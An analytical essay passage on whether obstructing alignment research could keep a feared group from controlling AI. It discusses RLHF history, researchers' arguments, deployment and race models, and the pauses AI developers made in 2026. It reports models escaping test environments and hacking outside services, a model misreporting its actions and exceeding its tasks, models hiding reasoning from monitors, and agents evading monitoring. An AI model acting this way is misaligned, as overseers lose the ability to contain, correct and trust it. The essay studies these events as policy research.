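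They also measure the wrong thing for the question of who leads. If ChatGPT brought everyone's systems forward by a month, q didn't change. Four weeks could matter in a race as close as the one in AI Futures Project's scenario, but only if one competitor lost them and the others didn't.

OpenAI gained on its rivals by turning a public result into a product. Its researchers had published the InstructGPT method in March 2022, so its rivals could have used it too. According to the first commenter, Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system by the time of the launch. If OpenAI had kept the paper to itself, as an advocate of secrecy might have wished, its rivals would have had a harder time catching up.

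### Safety that the market supplies

Nielsen generalizes from this history. He calls alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make a better product, one that stays close to what customers, governments and the media want. They have no similar reason to pay for safety that nobody buys, such as preventing the spread of cheap and terrible weapons once AI makes them easy to design. He argues that alignment research therefore reduces some dangers but brings the others sooner, because it makes superintelligence easier to develop commercially.

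He also thinks most alignment research centralises power in the AI companies. He suggests that anyone working on safety ask whether their work does this or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence.

Two months after publishing the essay, he added a postscript answering objections. Some readers had asked whether he wanted rogue AI running around. He replied that they were confusing one part of the problem with the whole. He compared alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms may need stronger ones to reach the Olympics, but one who only lifts weights will get worse at swimming. In his view, the goal alignment is supposed to serve is a world that can survive superintelligence.

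His colleague Steve Byrnes raised a harder objection. If the world is heading towards a singleton, a single AI or group that dominates it, he argued, then everything depends on the singleton's aims, and alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a subsidiary goal, and that companies will probably always supply plenty of it. But he conceded that the focus on alignment has probably brought a singleton closer in time, though it has probably also made it less likely that there will be one at all. He called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

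That concession counts against obstructing alignment research as a way to prevent domination by one group. If Nielsen is right on both counts, less alignment research would delay a singleton but make one more likely. He gives no figures for either effect, so it would be rash to base a strategy on them.

Nielsen's argument about supply is a bigger problem for someone who wants to obstruct alignment research. He advises people against working on market-supplied safety because the world always has enough people willing to do what capital wants. That is a decent reason to choose a different job, but refusing a post hardly reduces the amount of alignment research if somebody else will take it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his fear that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, since a researcher the company could easily have replaced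 did little to speed up AI development. Both claims can be true only if they concern different things, for example if the fear is about the field as a whole and the supply argument is about one more recruit.

### Christiano's defence and Critch's condition

Christiano defends his work on RLHF more on safety grounds than on commercial ones. Before 2017, he says, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in how such training would eventually fail. He expected it to fail because people can't always evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, and because an AI could behave well throughout training and turn on its makers afterwards. He thought researchers needed a working version of the simple method before anybody could study those failures or persuade others to take them seriously.

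He also argues against holding such work back, comparing it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against taxation. Even if holding the work back slowed AI for a while, he thinks people would keep underestimating what AI could do, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they found out. He thinks this would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. His wild guess is that his part in RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

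He is not a neutral judge of his own work, but the people who blame RLHF for the race haven't produced a better estimate. He also doesn't defend all RLHF work. He thinks researchers should be able to say which important failure their work addresses, and that improving RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment.

One of Christiano's critics argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did neither harm nor good, and if they wouldn't have, he is responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that the main effect anyone in science has is to get something done sooner and in a different way, and that both the harm and the benefit are matters of degree. The same reasoning applies to obstruction. Refusing to work on something that others will do anyway may delay it slightly, and the value of that delay depends on who was about to use the result.

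Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, holds roughly that position. He agrees with Nielsen that advances in alignment nearly always speed AI up, because companies use the ability to "make an AI system do what you want" almost at once, both to ship products and to build tools for their own developers. A coding assistant that follows instructions can help somebody write an unsafe AI. Methods for seeing inside a model help its makers understand what they are building, which lets them build it faster. Critch doesn't think this means people should stop. In his opinion, faster progress isn't always worse, and he was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the public could start learning to deal with it. He concludes that no technical result is safe in itself, so researchers have to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

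One reader proposed BadLlama, a public demonstration that people could strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama models, as an exception. The reader suggested that such work was good whoever used it, because it frightens companies into taking more care. Another reader answered that it was good because it was public. If one secretive company had held the same result, it would just have had a way around the safeguards.

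Critch's condition implies that alignment research can affect q in different directions. A test that reveals hidden goals in a model might help a company if only that company has it, but might restrain the company if a regulator has it. An obstructor who cuts the whole field gives up both the help and the restraint.

### Why comparing companies doesn't settle it

Ranking AI developers by how seriously they take safety would not show who has the best models, because companies at both ends of the ranking are competitive. Anthropic puts a lot of effort into safety and had a model that the Pentagon found hard to give up. Nielsen observes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek appears to have few or no safeguards against helping with biological weapons, yet it still competes.

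Even a strong correlation between alignment research and leadership across all the companies wouldn't show that the research had put anyone ahead. A company with plenty of revenue can afford both a large safety team and a large computing cluster, so it would rank high on both measures even if the safety team contributed nothing to its lead. Researchers also move between companies, so if Anthropic and OpenAI both benefited from RLHF, that is partly because some of the same people worked at both.

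Safety ratings could also miss the relevant kind of alignment. A developer that leaves out refusals may still train its model hard to follow instructions, which would give it a poor safety record but very good intent alignment. Hegseth's other vendors, who never raised Anthropic's concerns, may well be in this position on military use. Someone who fears an obedient AI in the wrong hands would worry about these developers, but a safety ranking would put them near the bottom.

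The InstructGPT experiment avoids most of these problems, because the researchers started from the same GPT-3 and changed only the training. It shows how alignment affects a product. We have only the argument over ChatGPT to judge how much a better product helps its maker's lead.

### What an outsider can withhold

Even if alignment helps a company lead, an obstructor can use this against a group they fear only if they can take that advantage away from the group.

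The InstructGPT paper describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team. The team paid the contractors and took most of its prompts from what customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Academics and charities had little to do with the project and couldn't have stopped it by refusing to take part, nor could they have withheld customer prompts they didn't own. Nielsen thinks this pattern is general, and that large companies spend more on technical alignment as they grow, until their work dominates AI safety. He has heard people at those companies say that nobody outside can contribute meaningfully. He doesn't believe this, but the claim suggests how much of the work happens inside the companies.

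People inside a company can have more effect by withholding their work, at least early on. Christiano names only a handful of people in his account of how RLHF reached language models, and several of them were there because they worried about safety. He had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but a colleague's team completed one in 2019. If these few people had refused to do the work, it might have taken even longer.

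People disagree about how much longer it would have taken. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says somebody else would probably have developed RLHF. He believes that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and come up with RLHF or something equally good. His critic replies that Schulman cared about safety himself and might have dropped the idea if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI.

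If refusal can ever work, it is probably in the years before a method has proved profitable. After ChatGPT, no company needed convincing that RLHF was valuable, and any competent machine-learning engineer could learn it from the published paper.

Companies have less reason to pay for the remaining alignment research. RLHF rewards answers that look good to the contractors, so somebody has to study answers that look good but aren't. Somebody also has to find out whether a model is behaving well only because it is in training. When Christiano published his defence, one reader suggested, without quite endorsing the idea, that product teams could develop RLHF themselves, since they would need it anyway, while safety researchers concentrated on the problems it left unsolved. Research on those problems depends more on people who do it out of conviction, and those are the people an obstructor has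 some hope of persuading to stop. Companies may also cut this research themselves, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

The evidence for this split is thin and concerns a single technique. It comes mainly from one paper's account of how the work was done and the recollections of people with a stake in the argument. Data on who pays for alignment research and how much of it ends up in products would be stronger evidence. The split may also change. Customers who give AI agents long tasks won't want agents that hide their mistakes, so companies could start paying for research on deception too. An outsider could then withhold even less of that research, and would do less damage by trying.

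If the split is roughly right, obstruction from outside works against the obstructor's own goals. The feared company keeps the training that makes its products useful, along with its customers, its revenue and the computing power that revenue pays for. The other groups lose ground unless obstruction also lowers q a lot, and nothing here suggests that boycotting the least commercial part of the field would lower it at all.

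## Do developers hold back when alignment problems are unsolved?

Even if an obstructor can't take away a feared group's lead, the group's leaders might still hold their system back because alignment is unsolved, as the halt assumption predicts. There is much more evidence on whether leaders do this than there was a year ago, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back in 2026.

### Problems that leaders can see

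In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai builds an argument on the halt assumption. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI, or let anyone else deploy it, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy an AI that has one, because they don't know there is a reason to wait. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree.

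His examples of legible problems include a model that says it wants to wipe out humanity and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Illegible problems are roughly those that most readers would dismiss as unreal. He expected that reaction, so he gave no examples of them at first.

This is why Dai thinks work on legible problems can do harm. If leaders are waiting for a solution, they will deploy sooner once they have one, which leaves less time for the problems they haven't noticed. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution. The argument occurred to him when he wondered why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

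An obstructor could easily turn this around. If solving legible problems brings deployment forward, leaving them unsolved should hold it back.

Dai's argument set off "alarm bells" for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, because it fits a pattern in which somebody makes a straightforward improvement, other people respond by doing something bad, and the moral is that nobody should have made the improvement. He allowed that the argument could still be right. The standard reply to such arguments is that good things are good, and a more sophisticated reply is to fix the bad response.

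Dai asked whether the case against capability research had the same form. Wentworth thought that case depended less on other people's mistakes, because capability research directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that even a dangerous model does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and that capability researchers also like to say that good things are good.

Dai seems right that an argument of this form can be sound. But Wentworth's suspicion also applies to someone who obstructs alignment research, because they withhold something good and count on developers to respond well. If the developers carry on regardless, the obstruction has only made their system less safe.

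Wentworth complained that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and his main example was RLHF. That would be a reason to avoid certain methods regardless of who ends up controlling AI, so it doesn't give people who fear a particular group any special reason to obstruct alignment research.

Other readers of Dai's post disputed the halt assumption. The one who named it pointed out that alignment problems were plainly unsolved and no important decision-maker was moving to halt AI development. Another expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even if somebody had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third thought people with the right incentives can be amazingly good at not noticing obvious problems. A fourth blamed the habits of the software industry, which has rushed out releases since it stopped shipping physical discs, because it can use customers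 as testers and fix faults later.

Dai replied to the last of these that his argument could be limited to the safety problems that are likely to hold up deployment. With that limit his reasoning holds, but there may not be many such problems.

### A rule for deployment

A simple rule shows when a developer would stop. Suppose it values aligned success at 100, misaligned failure at −200 and waiting at 0. If it believes that its system is aligned with probability b, the expected value of deploying is

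100b − 200(1 − b) = 300b − 200.

The value of deploying, 300b − 200, is above 0 only if b is above 2/3. Suppose a second developer expects to lose to a rival if it waits, and values that outcome at −80. It will deploy if 300b − 200 is above −80, so b only has to be above 0.4.

Suppose obstruction lowers the real chance of alignment, a, from 0.7 to 0.5, and both developers know it. For each of them, the expected value of deploying falls from 10 to −50. The first developer stops because it values waiting at 0, while the second still deploys because it values waiting at −80. Obstruction on this scale stops only developers who value waiting at more than −50.

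The threshold also depends on how bad the developer expects failure to be. A developer that expects nothing worse than embarrassing headlines might value misaligned failure at −20. If it values waiting at 0, it would deploy at any b above 1/6.

Dai's claim fits the rule if b and a can differ. Imagine a system with two possible problems, one legible and one illegible, and a 60% chance that each is absent. The first developer sees only the legible problem, so b is 0.6 and it waits. The real chance of alignment, a, is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Research then raises the chance that the legible problem is absent to 90%. This raises b to 0.9, so the developer deploys, but a is only 0.54 and the true expected value of deploying is −38. The research has made the system safer, but the expected outcome is worse because the developer no longer waits. If the developer had also known about the second problem,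 b would have been 0.54 and it would have kept waiting.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI held something back at least four times in the summer and early autumn of 2026.

In July, staff were trying out a model that OpenAI had trained to work on a task for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

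A larger pause came in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Soon afterwards, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

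OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

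The third pause began on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to reach a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

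On 28 September OpenAI also shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its permitted tasks without checking first. According to Mint, OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task gets hard, and had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

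A leading company had a more persistent product almost ready, found alignment problems in it and didn't sell it. This is the best example supporting the assumption that developers halt when alignment problems are unsolved.

Anthropic held back less, or at least less publicly. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks in the summer. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, says that Anthropic also postponed a stage of pretraining to improve security and suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

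### What didn't stop

The reader who named the halt assumption offered one piece of evidence against it. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

This shows that a very public failure needn't put off a government customer, but it is weaker evidence of what leaders would do if they feared a catastrophe. Another reader of Dai's post remarked that it wasn't surprising that nobody stopped, because the AI systems companies were releasing at the time weren't very dangerous. Officials who saw Grok's failure as an embarrassment would have had a low threshold, like the developer that valued failure at −20.

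Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is stronger evidence. The company dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the deployment rule. A company with a safe lead can value waiting at about 0, while a company without one may value it nearer −80.

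OpenAI's pauses were also short and partial. Fortune reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in August. The September halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese report on a policy document OpenAI published in November. Training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that during the halt, OpenAI cut off internet access for the models it was training and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

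Those are improvements in containment, which make it harder for a model to get out, whether or not it would try. This should discourage anyone obstructing alignment research, because a developer that can end a pause by improving containment doesn't have to wait for that research. The containment may still not be good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that an earlier review had found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

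On 5 November OpenAI released another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model is designed to find and exploit security flaws. In August the possibility that Astra would be rated "Critical" had helped to slow training, yet by November OpenAI was selling a model with that rating. The two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, since the rating measures what a model can do and OpenAI had tightened its safeguards in the meantime. But they suggest that crossing a danger threshold is more likely to lead to restrictions than to a lasting stop.

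### Did pausing cost OpenAI its position?

So far there is little sign that developers hold back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. OpenAI said the new model beat the most powerful version of Anthropic's Fable on a benchmark of professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

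OpenAI's underlying research hadn't obviously suffered either. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published figures on how well its models predict text and code, which he considers the best guide to progress in AI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that improvement on this measure sped up sharply in 2026, the year of the pauses. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power.

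Pausing had some disadvantages for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also put off its stock market listing until 2027, whereas Anthropic went public in November. But many things besides a pause can delay a listing, and the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable is OpenAI's own. Nobody knows where OpenAI would be if it had never paused.

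The pauses set the developer back only slightly, which limits how well they support the halt assumption. They show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two, especially while its main rival is also slowing parts of its work, but not what it would do if stopping meant losing the race. OpenAI's leaders may have valued these pauses at something like −5. In that case, they would have carried on only if b was above 0.65, close to the threshold of 2/3 for a pause valued at 0. The obstructor needs them to stop even when a pause would set them back much further, and no pause in 2026 came close to testing that.

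Some people at AI companies doubt that developers would hold back. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that the most powerful unreleased models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some wanted to stop training new models, and researchers feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The sources were anonymous and had an interest in being heard, but the debate itself is evidence that visible problems have some influence inside the companies.

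### Holding a model back from the public

The people Mills interviewed also described a third option, which the deployment rule leaves out. A company can keep its best model for itself.

Developers can still use a model they haven't released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. A model that can do that can probably also help its owner with AI research.

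A decision like this would do very little for someone who fears OpenAI. Customers and competitors would lose access to the model while OpenAI kept it, which might even widen the gap between them. An obstructor therefore needs the feared group to stop even internal use of the system, and preferably to stop training it.

Internal use isn't safe either. A reader of Dai's post pointed out in 2025 that a catastrophe could begin during testing or training, before deployment, and the Hugging Face hack did begin in a test. The Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

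### What revealed the problems

Obstruction can cause halts only if developers find out that their systems are misaligned. In 2026 they found out in several ways, and obstruction would have affected some of these ways far more than others.

Alignment testing had little to do with the August pause. One trigger was an attack on other companies' computers, which the victims could have noticed themselves. The other was a finding about what Astra could do, regardless of its goals. Both could have happened even if nobody had been studying alignment. The July pause came from watching a model at work, which revealed failures that the existing tests had missed.

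The September alarm is harder to classify. OpenAI treats monitoring and alignment as separate safeguards, but the monitoring system it described in August starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such detectors depend on the kind of interpretability research that some people want to keep secret. Without an alarm, the agent could have kept using its internet connection for much longer than two and a half hours.

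OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because alignment tests showed that it misreported its own actions and exceeded its instructions, though it had improved on other measures. Without those tests, the company would have seen a harder-working model and probably released it in October.

So the halt that best supports the obstructor's theory happened because of alignment research. If someone had obstructed that research, OpenAI would have known less about GPT-6.1 Astra and been no more worried about it.

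For example, suppose that 70 out of every 100 systems like the first developer's are aligned. This developer waits unless b is above 2/3, and it has a test that catches two thirds of the misaligned systems and never flags an aligned one. Out of every 100 systems, the test flags 20, which the developer holds back. It deploys the other 80, of which 70 are aligned and 10 aren't.

Without the test, the developer still believes b is 0.7, which is above its threshold, so it deploys all 100 systems. That puts 30 misaligned systems in use instead of 10, and the number of aligned ones stays at 70. If the developer belongs to the feared group, the group has lost only the chance to repair the 20 systems that the test would have flagged, while those systems now run with goals that nobody chose. Losing the chance to repair them could matter, because OpenAI planned to keep training the base of GPT-6.1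 Astra for later models, according to Asianet Newsable.

Obstruction might also deprive the developer of good training methods, so that only 50 of the 100 systems are aligned. With no test to reveal the change, the developer would still believe b was 0.7, so it would expect a value of 10 from deploying and get −50. The developer that stopped when a fell to 0.5 did so because it knew a had fallen.

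An obstructor would do better to block the methods that make systems aligned and leave the tests alone. This is difficult in practice because developers also use test results to improve their training, as OpenAI did with the failures it found in July. The research that outsiders have the best chance of withholding also includes much of the work on detecting deception, so a general boycott would probably do more damage to warnings of misalignment than to the product.

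The warnings are already getting weaker. Researchers have relied on monitors that read the reasoning models write out before they act. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitor. A developer that trusted such a monitor would become more confident as its models got better at fooling the monitor.

### Could missing evidence cause a halt?

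All of this assumes that a developer without test results keeps its earlier beliefs about the system. It might instead refuse to deploy until somebody shows that the system is safe. Obstructing alignment research could then halt deployment for a very long time, because nobody could show that the system is safe without tests.

OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In its August statement, it demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In its November policy document, it calls for "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and accepts that they will slow releases, IT之家 reports. But OpenAI decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If good tests became scarce, it could wait or accept a weaker safety case, and a company that was falling behind its competitors would be tempted to accept the weaker case.

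A standard that several companies shared would be harder to relax. Pachocki proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (central passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word or part of a word, so a lower score means a better model. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

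If every leading developer accepted such a limit, obstructing alignment research might achieve what its supporters want. Delaying the new monitor would prolong the halt, and developers couldn't end the halt just by believing there was no problem.

OpenAI's rivals haven't accepted its proposed speed limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* casts doubt on whether they will, particularly Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, and the developers who let anyone download their models. The measurements are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which gives its models lower perplexity per token and would make them look closer to the limit than they are.

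A developer could also cheat a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest, so it could stay within the limit. They think a perplexity limit would be good but that other ways of slowing AI down would be better.

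If a limit held, slower developers could catch up while the leader waited. That would benefit someone who fears the leader, but they would do more to bring it about by campaigning for the limit than by boycotting the research meant to lift it.

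## Does scarce safety knowledge favour the least cautious competitor?

Developers differ in how sure they have to be that a system is aligned before they deploy it. When nobody can be very sure, the ones with low standards may be the only ones that go ahead. Obstruction would then make those developers more likely to control AI relative to the others, which can't happen in the two-probability model because obstruction there cuts every group's chances in the same proportion.

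### When only one developer waits

Of the two developers from the deployment rule, the careful one deploys only if it believes its system has more than a 2/3 chance of being aligned, while the other needs only 0.4. Suppose the careful developer has a 60% chance of finishing first, and the first system deployed determines who controls AI. Obstruction lowers the real chance of alignment, a, from 0.7 to 0.5, and both developers know this.

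| Who controls AI | a = 0.7 | a = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| The less careful developer | 0.28 | 0.50 | +0.22 |
| Nobody (misaligned AI) | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

When each developer's system has a 0.7 probability of being aligned, both are willing to deploy. If that probability falls to 0.5, the careful developer stops and the less cautious one deploys, even if it was behind. The less cautious developer's chance of controlling AI nearly doubles, although its system is now less likely to be aligned.

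So obstruction can change who controls AI. An obstructor who fears the careful developer gets what they wanted, and accident risk rises by 20 points. But people often fear a group because they think it is ruthless, and a ruthless group is more likely to be the one that needs only 0.4. In that case, obstruction helps the group the obstructor fears.

A weakness of the example is that the careful developer values waiting at 0, which is odd if a rival is about to deploy a system that is as likely as its own to be misaligned. Suppose instead that it values losing to the rival at −80 and a disaster at −200, whoever causes it. Then waiting is worth 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × (−200) = −140, while deploying first is worth −50. A developer that weighed only these outcomes would deploy despite its standards.

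The careful developer will stay out only if something else holds it back, such as a law, a regulator or a policy it can't easily drop, or if it doesn't know how close the rival is. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a pause when it lacks a significant lead suggests that a company's own policy may not be enough. If both developers deploy at 0.5, the careful one again has a 60% share of the cases in which anyone controls AI, and obstruction has only made the winner's system more dangerous.

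### A race in which everybody skimps

The best-known model of this pressure is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

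A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two amounts are equal, at

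s = μ/(e·n),

or at s = 1 if μ is at least e·n. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(e·n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team doesn't gain by cutting corners to overtake.

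These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. The researchers were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities increases it.

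Much of this has little to do with obstruction. The finding about information concerns knowledge of who is ahead, not of how to align an AI, so it doesn't support keeping alignment results secret. Later work also casts doubt on the finding. *Information in risky technology races* summarises a more recent model in which public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least early on, and warns against relying too much on any one model, including its own.

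The model also does not select for reckless teams. Competition makes every team less careful, but the most capable team still wins in all three cases because all the teams have the same values and would make the same choice in the same position.

Enmity (e) is more relevant. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. An obstructor must have this preference about the group it fears, and a developer who shared it would be a very dangerous competitor.

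The model has no term for how well people understand alignment, but one can be added by letting the winner's AI succeed with probability k·s, where k is lower when alignment knowledge is scarce. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, k multiplies both what a team gains by cutting safety and what it loses, so it cancels out and every team chooses the same s as before, taking no extra care to offset a lower k. In the first row of the table, lowering k from 1 to 0.7 would therefore cut the chance of success from 50% to 35%.

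### The alignment tax

In the score c − s, total safety lowers a team's score by a full point, and this loss is its alignment tax. *To regulate or not* (2019), an evolutionary model of an AI race, splits the tax into a cost that only safe teams pay and a loss of speed. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers divide their spending between safety and performance, so whatever they spend on safety can't go to performance.

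Alignment research can lower the tax. Ouyang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they found a way to recover most of the test performance that InstructGPT had lost in training. In the race model, the score becomes c − t·s, where t is the tax on total safety. Halving t has the same effect on the race as doubling μ, because only the size of capability differences relative to the tax matters. The last row of the table therefore shows the risks in the first row after research halves the tax, and they are lower in every column.

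A lower tax also affects who wins when teams differ in how much they care about safety. Suppose one team always insists on s = 1, another always settles for s = 0.5, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds the other team's by more than t/2.

| Tax on total safety (t) | Careful team wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 44% |
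| 0.5 | 28% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |

Obstruction keeps t high, so the careful team must sacrifice more to maintain its standards, even though the careless team gets no better at building AI. Rendall and colleagues expect something like this in a real race, where those "prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

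How much a safety measure reduces an AI's usefulness also affects whether a developer adopts it at all. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this loss of usefulness as an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, though perhaps not the main one. Developers who would never accept a large loss of usefulness could therefore still adopt a method that causes a small one.

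The benefit of this may be limited. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidies for safety-conscious developers reliably make a race safer only if those developers are much more safety-conscious than their rivals. A lower tax for everyone differs from a subsidy, but it can also speed up a developer that is only slightly more safety-conscious than the one behind it.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research will put careful companies further behind if reckless ones ignore it. The research gives careful companies more reasons to hold back, and caution costs a company money, as when Anthropic lost its Pentagon work. Reckless companies therefore have financial reasons to reject even convincing safety research.

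Some safety research, such as a new test for deception, may delay the company that uses it without delaying its competitors. But a careful company can adopt a training method that makes a model more honest without making it slower, and still keep up. Blocking only such methods would help careless companies. Blocking only the tests might help a careful company keep its place in the race, but the company could then deploy systems that it should have held back.

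### When safer technology invites more risk

All this assumes that developers won't take more risks when safety improves, but they might. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver wearing a seatbelt may drive a bit faster.

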